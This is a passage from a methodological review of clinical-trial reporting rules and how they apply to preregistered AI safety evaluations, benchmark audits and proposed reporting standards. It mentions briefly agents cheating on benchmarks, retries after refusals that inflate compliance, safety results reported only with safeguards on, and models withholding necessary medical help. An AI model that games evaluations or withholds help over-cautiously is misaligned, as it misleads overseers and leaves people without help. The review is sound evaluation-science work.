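Trial reports often covered the first four before 2019. The fifth, which deals with intercurrent events, is the main innovation. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what the measurements mean or prevents them from being taken. For example, a patient who takes another painkiller may report less pain at week 12, but the score no longer reflects the new drug alone. A patient who dies before week 12 has no score for that week.

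Some intercurrent events are also protocol deviations, such as taking a forbidden painkiller. But a patient who stops the drug because of nausea, as the protocol allows, has had an intercurrent event without a deviation. A visit two days late is a deviation but probably doesn't change what the pain score means.

*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* uses extra painkillers to illustrate ICH's strategies for handling intercurrent events. The next table applies all five strategies to a second invented version of the knee trial, in which nobody stops early. In the drug group, 30 of the 200 patients take extra painkillers. Of those 30, 15 reach the target, as do 75 of the other 170. In the placebo group, 80 patients take extra painkillers. Of those 80, 44 reach the target, as do 40 of the other 120.

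| Strategy | How it treats patients who take extra painkillers | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses their week-12 score as it is | 45% | 42% |
| Composite | Counts them as failures | 37.5% | 20% |
| While on treatment | Uses their last score before the extra painkiller | 39% | 22% |
| Hypothetical | Estimates their result if they had taken none | 40.5% | 28% |
| Principal stratum | Looks only at patients who would need none on either treatment | Unknown | Unknown |

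With the same patients and the same scores, the drug's advantage is 3 points under the first strategy and 17.5 under the second. Both figures are correct. The first describes what happens when doctors prescribe the drug and patients take whatever else they need, while the second describes how often patients get enough relief without extra painkillers.

The third row also uses the number of patients who had already reached the target before they took extra painkillers, which was 3 of the 30 in the drug group and 4 of the 80 in the placebo group. The fourth row is based on the assumption that 20% of these patients would have reached the target without the extra painkillers. Researchers can't observe this in any trial, so they need to test how much the result changes under other assumptions.

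The last row is the hardest to fill because each patient received only one of the two treatments. Many of the 170 would have needed extra painkillers on the placebo, so comparing 75 of 170 (44%) with 40 of 120 (33%) would compare different kinds of patients. The per-protocol analysis has the same problem, and researchers can get around it only with further assumptions.

Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers ignore the event and use everyone's data, which largely corresponds to intention-to-treat. *The estimands framework*, a guide to the addendum, notes that this strategy suits events that would also happen in routine care but can't be used for death. Researchers choose a strategy for each type of event instead of one for the whole trial. For example, the company could treat extra painkillers as failures but use the final scores of patients who stopped because of nausea. It has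 to choose before the trial because, as the table shows, it could gain by choosing afterwards.

In December 2025, six years after ICH finished its addendum on estimands, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues published a list of topics that still need clarification (*Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, 2025). They wrote on behalf of an industry working group.

### Selective publication and the effect of registration

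Antidepressant trials provide clear evidence that medicine needed such rules. To get a drug approved in the United States, companies register their trials with the FDA and submit the results, including those they never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA files on 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with journal articles.

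The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were presented as positive, and only 3 were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

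Because Turner and colleagues compared two records of the same trials, differences between drugs or patients can't explain the gap. The study doesn't show whether companies, researchers or journals were responsible, or test whether public registration helps. A follow-up in 2022 covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found better reporting. Of the 15 trials that the FDA hadn't judged positive, seven were reported in journals as not positive. Registration may have contributed to the improvement, but so may the publicity the first study received.

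*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looks more directly at registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and published between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when researchers had to register their primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, only 2 (8%) did.

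The drop is too large to be chance, but registration was not the only thing that changed. Heart patients were getting better standard care by the 2000s, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an additional benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Because registration began for all the trials at about the same time, a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes over the same period.

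Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hadn't changed, and trials with industry co-funding were no more likely to find a benefit. They also found that about half of the later trials reported a significant benefit on an outcome other than the primary one. Without registration, the researchers running those trials could have presented that outcome as the main result. Registration therefore plausibly caused part of the drop, but the study can't show how much.

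### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registering an outcome doesn't stop researchers from publishing a different one. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Fewer than half (147) had been registered before the end of the trial with a clear primary outcome, and 46 of those showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues could tell which result the change favoured in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant one.

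The COMPare project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct such problems when someone pointed them out. For six weeks in 2015, the team checked every trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol, or against its registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was public. On average, the 67 articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without labelling them as new.

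The team wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to declare such changes. Some editors objected that registry entries can be vaguer or less up to date than protocols. This is a fair point about individual cases, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so readers often had only the registry entry to check.

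The COMPare results show that in 2015 journals that required registration often didn't compare an article with the registered plan before publishing it, and that two of the most prestigious journals left the record uncorrected afterwards. Registration was still useful, because the team couldn't have found many of the discrepancies without registry entries.

Many trials have also missed legal deadlines for reporting their results. US law requires many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, and the government can fine sponsors that don't. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government had not yet fined anyone, even though the website makes it easy to see which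 trials are late.

### Evidence on reporting checklists

The evidence that CONSORT improves articles is extensive but mostly observational. Hopewell and colleagues cite a 2012 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items than journals that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for only five items, and many of the evaluations had weak or unclear methods.

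Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't prove cause and effect. Journals with more staff and more experienced authors may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish thorough articles. Endorsement also ranges from a line in the instructions for authors to a check of each manuscript, so the comparison is probably weak evidence of what strict enforcement would achieve.

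Two randomised experiments provide stronger evidence about cause, but their results disagree. In *COBWEB*, Barnes and colleagues (2015) asked 41 master's and doctoral students to write the methods section of a trial report in six parts. For three parts chosen at random, the students had a tool with the relevant CONSORT items, a list of key details and examples of good reporting. Those parts scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness and the rest scored 5.0, a difference of 2.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 2.7). The 2025 version of CONSORT has an expanded checklist that similarly breaks each item into key details.

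The second experiment, *WebCONSORT* (2016), took place under ordinary conditions. Authors revising articles for 46 journals received a link either to an online tool that combined the relevant CONSORT checklists or to a site without it. Among 197 trial reports, those in the tool group covered 51% of the required items and the others 47%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2 to 10 points, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

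The students in *COBWEB* had the checklist in front of them as they wrote, while the authors in *WebCONSORT* had already written and submitted their articles. This timing could explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in participants, tools and scoring. *WebCONSORT* found problems in ordinary use. In about a quarter of its articles, authors picked the wrong specialised checklist or missed one they needed. The analysis left out more than a third of the articles that authors had entered, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials.

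## Preregistered AI evaluations: what registration revealed

Some AI evaluators now register their studies as medical researchers do, often on the Open Science Framework, a public site that stores a research plan with a time stamp. Gringras registered the scaffold experiment and two other studies, one of medical advice and one of academic papers about AI. All three papers describe how the study departed from its plan. Because they share an author, they are better evidence of what can go wrong in a registered evaluation than of how often problems occur.

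### Nine deviations in the scaffold experiment

The registration set the main hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring rules and the 2-point equivalence margin. The October 2026 version of the paper lists nine places where the work departed from the plan or once appeared to have done so.

| Item | Registered plan | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark instructions | In the system prompt | As registered |
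| Scoring of refusal prompts | A model as judge | As registered |
| Critic's revisions | At most one | As registered |
| ReAct tools | Calculator, text search, scratchpad | As registered |
| Alternative analyses | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 main ones and 384 exploratory ones |
| Statistical model | Mixed model with a separate baseline for each question | Logistic regression with errors grouped by question |
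| Output limit | 1,024 tokens direct, 2,048 in scaffolds | 1,024 everywhere, by mistake |
| Models | Five | Six, after the addition of Mistral Large 2 |
| Context length | Not specified | Short contexts only in the main analysis |

The scoring row is this study's best argument for registration. An early version of the paper departed from the plan by using a keyword classifier on the refusal prompts instead of the registered judge. The judge's scores later contradicted or weakened most of the exploratory findings that relied on the classifier. Without a plan on record, readers could not have known which scorer had been planned.

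The wrong output limit halved the maximum reply length in the scaffolds. On the refusal prompts, the last call used at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged responses but in fewer than 2% of GPT-5.2's, so any damage from the low limit would have affected Gemini far more.

The change of statistical model is harder to assess. Both models account for the relation between answers to the same question. In February, Gringras explained that the software had failed to fit the registered model, and that the attempted fits had all given the same estimates. Readers can't check either statement because, according to the October version, no record of those fits survives. The choice of model affects only the significance tests. The percentage-point effects, including the 7.3-point loss under map-reduce, are simple differences between safety rates and would be the same with either model.

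Adding Mistral also made little difference. Gringras added it before unblinding the results, and it lost 6.1 points under map-reduce, which is close to the average.

The record of deviations contained errors. In the February table, Gringras reported that the ReAct agent had no tools, that the critic setup allowed two revisions, and that the benchmark instructions were in the user's message. In the October version, all three follow the plan, and the logs contain thousands of ReAct runs with tool calls. The ReAct effects for Opus 4.6, Llama 4 and Mistral are the same in both versions, so Gringras probably corrected the description without repeating the runs. Someone has to check a list of deviations against the code and logs, just as they would a score.

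### The 2,696 exclusions

Gringras collected 62,808 records and excluded 2,696 of them (4.3%). Of the excluded records, 2,000 were answers from an older Gemini model, 625 were empty replies, 66 had the wrong stored prompt, and 5 were replies the judge could not score.

The empty replies included 519 that had reached the output limit, so the mistaken setting may have caused some of the exclusions. The rules also treated similar accidents very differently, excluding a reply with no visible text but counting a multiple-choice reply as unsafe if it was cut off before its final letter.

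The judge at first failed on about 1,000 replies, so Gringras had it score them again. To check whether the judge had changed in the meantime, Gringras also compared old and new labels for 10,870 replies, and 98.3% matched.

Gringras uses two analyses, with names borrowed from medicine. The intention-to-treat analysis counts unreadable answers as unsafe, and the per-protocol analysis leaves them out. The choice between them matters most for Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct.

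| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple choice | Direct | ReAct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers | 1.0% | 3.4% | +2.4 |
| Safe answers, intention-to-treat | 93.5% | 91.8% | −1.6 |
| Safe answers, per-protocol | 94.4% | 95.0% | +0.6 |

ReAct more than tripled the share of answers that the program could not read. It produced a gain of 0.6 points among the readable answers, but counting the unreadable ones turned that into a loss of 1.6 points. The loss is the relevant figure for someone who needs a usable answer from the whole system.

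This is the only one of the 18 comparisons between a scaffold and the direct setup in which the sign changes. For DeepSeek under map-reduce, leaving out unreadable answers increases the loss from 23.1 to 25.0 points, because more of its direct answers were unreadable.

A per-protocol analysis can mislead here, as in a drug trial, because each setup loses different cases. Unlike in most trials, though, every question ran in every setup, so an evaluator could limit the comparison to questions with readable answers in both. That comparison would still leave out questions that tend to produce unreadable answers.

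### The February and October versions

In the February version, Gringras analysed all 62,808 records. Comparing its results with those of October shows which conclusions depended on the corrections.

| Result | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Records analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Map-reduce effect | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| ReAct effect | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Critic effect | −0.6 points (p = 0.066) | −0.8 points (p = 0.017) |
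| Format gap on sycophancy | 19.6 points | 19.6 points |
| Format gap on BBQ | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Reliability of a combined score, *G* | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

The loss under map-reduce remained, as did the large and opposite changes in sycophancy for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. The critic's effect changed by only about 0.2 points but became statistically significant. It was within the 2-point equivalence margin in both versions, so the conclusion based on that margin was more stable than the one based on the p-value.

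The gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on BBQ shrank from 16.2 to 4.9 percentage points. Open-ended answers scored 99.2% in both versions, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. The number of records in the format experiment stayed at 4,400, which suggests that Gringras rescored existing answers. In February, Gringras had called the original gap the study's most striking example of format dependence and attributed it mostly to the difficulty of expressing uncertainty on a multiple-choice question.

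The claim about combined scores also weakened. In February, Gringras concluded that the models' safety rankings reverse completely from one benchmark to another, so a combined score has no reliability. The October estimate and its wide interval don't support that conclusion, but they are still reasons not to base a deployment decision on the combined score.

Another correction concerns the separately registered follow-up experiment with chains of four calls. In February, Gringras described it as a confirmatory test on fresh questions, but all 600 questions were also in the main experiment. Gringras also didn't run the registered tests, and counted errors that the plan would have excluded. In the October version, Gringras therefore treats the results as purely descriptive. This correction is arguably more serious than any of the nine listed deviations, because it changes the kind of evidence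 the experiment provides.

Some registered predictions also failed. Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA, which was meant as a control, but map-reduce caused its largest loss on that benchmark. Because the prediction was on record, Gringras could not later present this loss as something the experiment had set out to find.

### Blank replies in a medical benchmark

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios in which a cautious answer could do harm. In one, a patient is running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly and can't find a doctor to prescribe more. The benchmark includes 22 matched pairs, with a patient asking in one version and a doctor in the other. Graders scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how much necessary help it left out.

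GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 replies in the main run. In the matched pairs, 73 of these empty replies were to doctors and none were to patients. The registered plan was to exclude empty replies, but the main analysis included 18 of them and gave each the worst possible score.

| GPT-5.2 | Empty replies scored 4 | Empty replies excluded, as registered |
|---|---|---|
| Average omission score | 1.13 | 0.64 |
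| Patients' score minus doctors' score | −0.52 | +0.41 |

With the empty replies included, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors than from patients. Without them, it withholds more from patients, as the other five models do. The choice also affects the test of the study's first hypothesis, that every model's typical omission score is above 0.5. All six models passed in the main analysis, but GPT-5.2 fails under the registered rules, with a p-value of 0.08. The registered analysis also counts each scenario, rather than each reply, as one data point, so the exclusions may not explain the whole difference.

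The registered rule isn't clearly better. A blank reply doesn't help a doctor, and excluding blank replies hides a failure that affected a third of GPT-5.2's replies to doctors. But 85 of the 86 blank replies had used all 2,048 available tokens, so a higher limit might have prevented them. Gringras didn't save the provider's stated reason for ending each reply, and so can't tell whether a filter or the limit was responsible. Readers can see from the registration that the main analysis wasn't the planned one, but they can't use it to decide which number to believe.

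In another important departure from its plan, the study used pilot data in the main analysis, which the registration had ruled out. Of the 785 main scores, 540 came from a pilot. For the other 245, only the omission scores survive, so other researchers can't fully check the results that used the rest of the grading.

In earlier versions of the paper, Gringras also mistakenly paired many scores from different replies by the same model when comparing two graders. After the correction, the measure of agreement, where 0 is chance, was 0.014, down from 0.045 in one earlier version and 0.066 in another. The conclusion that the graders barely agreed didn't change. Registration could not have prevented this error, since the plan was sound and the fault was in the data.

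The study found no support for two of its eight hypotheses. One was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. The test used only five models, so the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant, and it was 0.10. Registering a hypothesis makes the result harder to leave out, but it doesn't ensure that the test has enough data to detect an effect.

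### Planned analyses that never ran

In the third study, *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) surveyed published academic papers to measure how far the models in them trailed the best ones available at the time. They had planned to extract the information with a small OpenAI model, but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token. They disclosed the change and compared the new model's output with that of other models and human coders.

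They also left out several registered analyses. One would have repeated the main tests using only models that were affordable at the time of each study, but they didn't have the historical prices it required for every model from 2022 to 2026. Another could not have worked as planned because it needed labels that varied within each paper, and every paper had only one label. Readers know about these omissions because the plan listed the analyses, but they usually can't tell when an unregistered study has abandoned one.

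The plan also set out results that would count against the study's thesis, such as fewer than 5% of abstracts drawing conclusions about AI in general. This was a useful commitment, but the 5% threshold was very easy to exceed, as the estimated share was over half. One of the three confirmatory tests was even easier to pass. It checked whether papers had tested a weaker model when a better one from the same family was available, but it included only papers for which a better one existed. The gap between the models was therefore certain to be positive, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the test can't show that the effect exists. Another confirmatory hypothesis, about papers with negative conclusions, failed.

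Starace's registered prediction about scaffolds on GAIA, that stronger models would depend less on them, also failed.

### Registering a search for the best setup

Many evaluators would object that elicitation needs trial and error. To find a model's best performance, they try different prompts, tools and budgets, so they can't specify the best setup in advance.

They can register the search instead. The plan would state how many setups the team will try, on which practice tasks, and when it will stop. The team then runs the winner on tasks it has kept aside. Without this last step, the winner's score is too high. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts on the same 100 tasks, and 13% of tasks flip between identical runs. Rerun noise alone then gives each score a standard deviation of

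√(0.13 / (2 × 100)) ≈ 2.5 points

The highest of ten such scores lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the best prompt would look about 4 points better than it is. Rerunning that prompt removes the error, and using new tasks also guards against a prompt that happens to suit the old ones.

Researchers can keep practice runs separate from testing. In the scaffold experiment, Gringras used about 130 cases per setup to check the software, then discarded those results. The follow-up with chains of calls shows that this separation can easily fail, even when the plan requires it.

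How much registration adds also depends on whether the claim is that a model can do something or that it can't. If a model breaks into a server once and the logs confirm it, the model can do it, whatever the team had planned. The evidence that a model can't break in depends on how hard the team tried to get it to, so registering a minimum level of effort beforehand would make that claim much more credible.

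### Keeping up with new models

A plan that names five models may be out of date before testing starts. Clinical trials handle similar problems with dated amendments, and evaluations can too. Adding Mistral before unblinding was a reasonable change of this kind. An evaluator could also register one protocol and reuse it for each new release, with a short amendment giving the model's name and settings.

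But naming the model isn't enough, as the substituted Gemini answers in the scaffold experiment show. The protocol should also require a check of which model the provider served on each run.

Long plans create a different problem, because researchers may not complete them. Gringras registered up to 2,000 alternative analyses and ran about 400, and the survey of academic papers also fell short of its plan. A shorter plan limited to the main result, the exclusions and the treatment of failures would be quicker to write and easier to follow.

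### Validity, and plans written after the results

Psychologists have had a similar dispute since many of their published findings failed to replicate. In 2018, Brian Nosek and colleagues argued in *The preregistration revolution* that registering a plan separates predictions from explanations that researchers think of after seeing the data. Aba Szollosi and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, that registration doesn't improve a weak theory. In machine learning, Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration template in 2023, partly because researchers can unintentionally reuse test data.

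The critics are right that a registered measure can still be a bad one. In the medical benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main grader and one of the models under test. By its own grading, it withheld much more from patients than from doctors, with a gap of 0.65 points on the 4-point scale, but Gringras reports that an independent judge put the gap at 0.06. Registration can't establish which grader is right. That takes outside evidence, such as scores from doctors, and here the evidence was mixed. Two doctors agreed with the independent judge about as well as they agreed with each other, but they used the same rubric, which gives a low omission score to a refusal that sends the patient somewhere useful. Registration only limits researchers' freedom to choose among measures after seeing which one gives the result they prefer.

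It is also easier to cheat on the timing of registration in AI research than in medicine. A drug trial recruits patients over months, in clinics where many people witness it. An evaluator can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, look at the scores and then register a plan that predicts them. Gringras and Salahshoor state that their registration was time-stamped before they posted the paper, but that doesn't establish that they wrote the plan before seeing the data.

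Evaluators can give stronger proof that they registered their plan before testing. They can register before they have access to the model, or have another organisation hold the tasks until the plan is public. They could also publish the provider's dated usage records, which would show when they first ran the model. A developer testing its own unreleased model can't rely on the release date as proof, because its staff can run the model long before outsiders can. For those tests, an outside group would need to hold either the tasks or the usage records.

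## Audits of published evaluations and the reporting standards proposed for them

A registered plan is useful only if readers can compare it with what the evaluators did, and most published evaluations leave out details needed for that comparison. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. One report used the benchmark's official scaffold and the other a custom one. The official scaffold had since changed, so it was hard to tell which version the first report had used. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

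### Twelve benchmark papers

They then scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight test agents, and the other four are older static tests, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without a harness. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields, depending on how much its authors disclosed in the paper and the accompanying code.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
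|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures counted by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the test environment. Agents usually work inside a container, a packaged copy of the software on the test machine. Several papers identified theirs by a tag, a label that developers can later attach to a different container. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required a digest for full marks, which is a code computed from the container's contents that changes whenever the contents do.

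The scores are rough, since a single auditor read each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the marks. The cost marks also look inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks for reporting its training costs, while the SWE-bench paper reported training time and got zero. Without the cost field, the averages rise to 0.47 for agent benchmarks and 0.71 for static ones, so the gap between the two groups doesn't depend on the cost marks.

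The sample is also weak evidence of how people report results today. The SWE-bench paper came out before most of the scaffolds now used on that benchmark, and later reports may describe their scaffolds better.

### Academic papers

Gringras and Salahshoor examined far more papers in *Frontier Lag*, their registered survey of academic work that tests language models. They used a language model to extract the settings from 4,766 full texts. For 3,052 of these papers, they could work out which settings applied to the model under test. Only 36 of those 3,052 (1.2%) disclosed all the applicable settings.

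Disclosure varied widely by setting. About 72% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 18% gave the date of the evaluation. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21% stated whether it was on. Of those on models that can use tools, fewer than 6% stated whether the model had access to any. Some of these omissions are probably harmless, but readers can't tell which ones. For example, authors who gave a model no tools may not have thought to mention it. The share of papers that disclosed everything rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the first months of 2026.

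Missing dates also weaken the survey's main result, the gap between the tested models and the best ones available. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was then 10.5 points on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. It would be 14.8 points if the evaluations took place on the day of publication and 3.8 if they took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the median gap was 3.5 points, though authors who report dates may also choose newer models. The survey therefore shows that academic papers test models that lag behind the best available, but it does not establish the size of the gap.

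Missing version names cause a similar problem. The survey counts 810 papers from 2025 as testing GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 174 of them named one. Most of the others wrote just "ChatGPT", which the registered rules treated as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

Papers in leading journals report more of these details, mainly the easier ones. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical papers in top journals. Of these papers, 97% gave the model version and 49% gave the exact prompt. Only 15% covered randomness in the answers, and 6% stated whether the model had web access.

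### Company reports

Developers' own reports appear to be worse. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the output limit. Where both a developer and an outside group had reported a result, the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' records contained 0.0%. The figures come from a community database, which may have missed some settings that the original reports included.

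Readers can seldom check one report against another, because only one party reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found especially large differences between the scores that four companies published for the same models in one week of September. On a test called AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's. The companies disclosed their setups only in part, so readers can't tell why the results differ. Marie also found that companies had copied many competitors' scores from leaderboards or from one another's announcements and listed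 them beside scores from new runs of their own models. The models in these tables were therefore not all run under the same conditions, though the tables look like controlled comparisons.

Drawing on earlier reviews, McCaslin and colleagues conclude that company reports on tests for dangerous capabilities often omit basic facts about the method. Some companies publish results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Others alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining how. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but Gringras found experimentally that changing the format and scorer can move results by almost 20 points, so readers need to know exactly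 what changed.

These audits show that reporting is poor in general, but none of them counts how often company safety reports disclose retries, fallbacks or excluded runs. We therefore can't tell from them how common scaffolding contamination is.

### The proposed standards

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Many of its items concern how a score leads to a decision. Developers following the standard state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They also report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results.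 Because the standard applies only to reporting, a report can meet every item and still describe a bad test.

NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks of all kinds, from choosing a test to reporting the results. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, but appears not to have published a final version by early December. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation and to address evaluations used for certification. A later NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers tests of uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. It is open for comment until February 2027.

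The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guidance on the NIST draft. The Network recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test code. It also recommends that they keep full logs of the tested model and any model that acts as a judge, label each log as debugging, development or final testing, and record the settings they discard while searching for the best setup. As a starting point, it suggests exploring on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final score, so that tuning does not inflate it.

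The Network calls preregistration best practice, but defines it as documenting and approving the experiments, along with draft reports, before work on the model begins. The definition doesn't mention a public time stamp. An organisation could follow it in private, leaving outsiders with no plan to compare with the results.

To develop Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. They then built software that collects public results, fills in a card for each and flags what is missing, so Evaluation Cards are closer to a database than a form. Their framework includes pilot runs, preregistration and changes made during a run, but the software mostly leaves these out because published reports seldom contain them. It relies instead on links to preregistration sites.

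OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations are the most explicit about the harness. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the number of turns, tokens, attempts and retries, the elapsed time, the cost, and how any confirmed cheating affected the score. It has a stake in these rules because the evaluators are testing its products. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex. This is a sensible minimum for a capability test because many users rely on Codex, but reports would also need to give the Codex version, since the software changes over time.

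The Network's guidance doesn't cover evaluations of agents, safeguards or propensities, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. OpenAI doesn't try to settle how to test propensities, and STREAM is limited to chemistry and biology. Three of the four proposed standards therefore don't cover tests of whether an agent deceives its users.

The next table uses STREAM's summary checklist and the fields that Reuel and colleagues describe. The Network's column also reflects much of the NIST draft, because the Network builds on it.

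| Item | STREAM | Network | Evaluation Cards | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Elicitation methods, but no version | Code version, prompts and settings | Prompt template and model settings | Harness and tools, but no version |
| Retries and attempts | Number of evaluation runs | Trials per item and how to combine them | Scoring rule, such as pass@1 | Attempts and retries |
| Fallback or served model | Exact version tested | Version, provider and known serving details | Standardised model name | Model, reasoning setting and safeguards |
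| Budget | No separate item | Reasoning effort | Output limit | Turns, tokens, time and cost |
| Exclusions | No item | Types of failure | No field | Samples compromised by refusals |
| Deviations | Whether conditions for rejecting the conclusion were registered | Changes during tuning; problems and fixes | Left to linked registrations | Changes of harness between evaluations |
| Grader | Grader, process and agreement with other graders | Grader settings and a check against people | Scoring method | Scoring method |
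| Logs | One example item and response | Full logs, kept but not necessarily published | Run data, where someone has contributed it | Supporting evidence, but not full logs |

None of the four proposed standards explicitly requires evaluators to report which model answered each request. A developer could report the exact version it meant to test even if another model had answered every request that a safety filter blocked. The Network's rule about providers comes closest, but it applies to the whole run rather than to each request.

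The standards also don't require a count of cases at each stage, from the tasks assigned to the results scored, with a reason for every loss. CONSORT's flow diagram does this for patients. OpenAI's count of refusals covers only one of the many reasons. Without the full count, a developer could follow any of these checklists and still drop a tenth of its runs as technical faults, so the true score could lie anywhere in a 10-point range. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for recording a run goes further and includes separate totals for refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, time-outs and wrong final results. But it counts only tasks that failed in the end, so it would omit a refusal followed by a successful retry.

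Reports should give the reason for retries as well as the number, because retries after refusals raise the compliance rate and retries after random server errors don't. OpenAI's list doesn't separate the two. None of the four proposed standards requires evaluators to publicly list their departures from a preregistered plan.

Published logs would let readers work out many of these facts. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories and, in *Rollout Cards*, proposed a standard for publishing the records of agents' runs. They point out that the same behaviour can get different scores when evaluators count different parts of a run or apply different reporting rules.

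### Legal requirements

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (it holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when someone repeats the work).

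These properties describe a good evaluation but don't specify what a company should publish. A company would struggle to show that its evaluation is reproducible, though, without a record of its harness version, settings and retry rules. The code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which gives companies a reason to document their budgets and tools.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't mention harness versions, retries or excluded runs. But it requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a final version of NIST's voluntary guide could gain some indirect legal weight.

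### Secrecy, careless answers and enforcement

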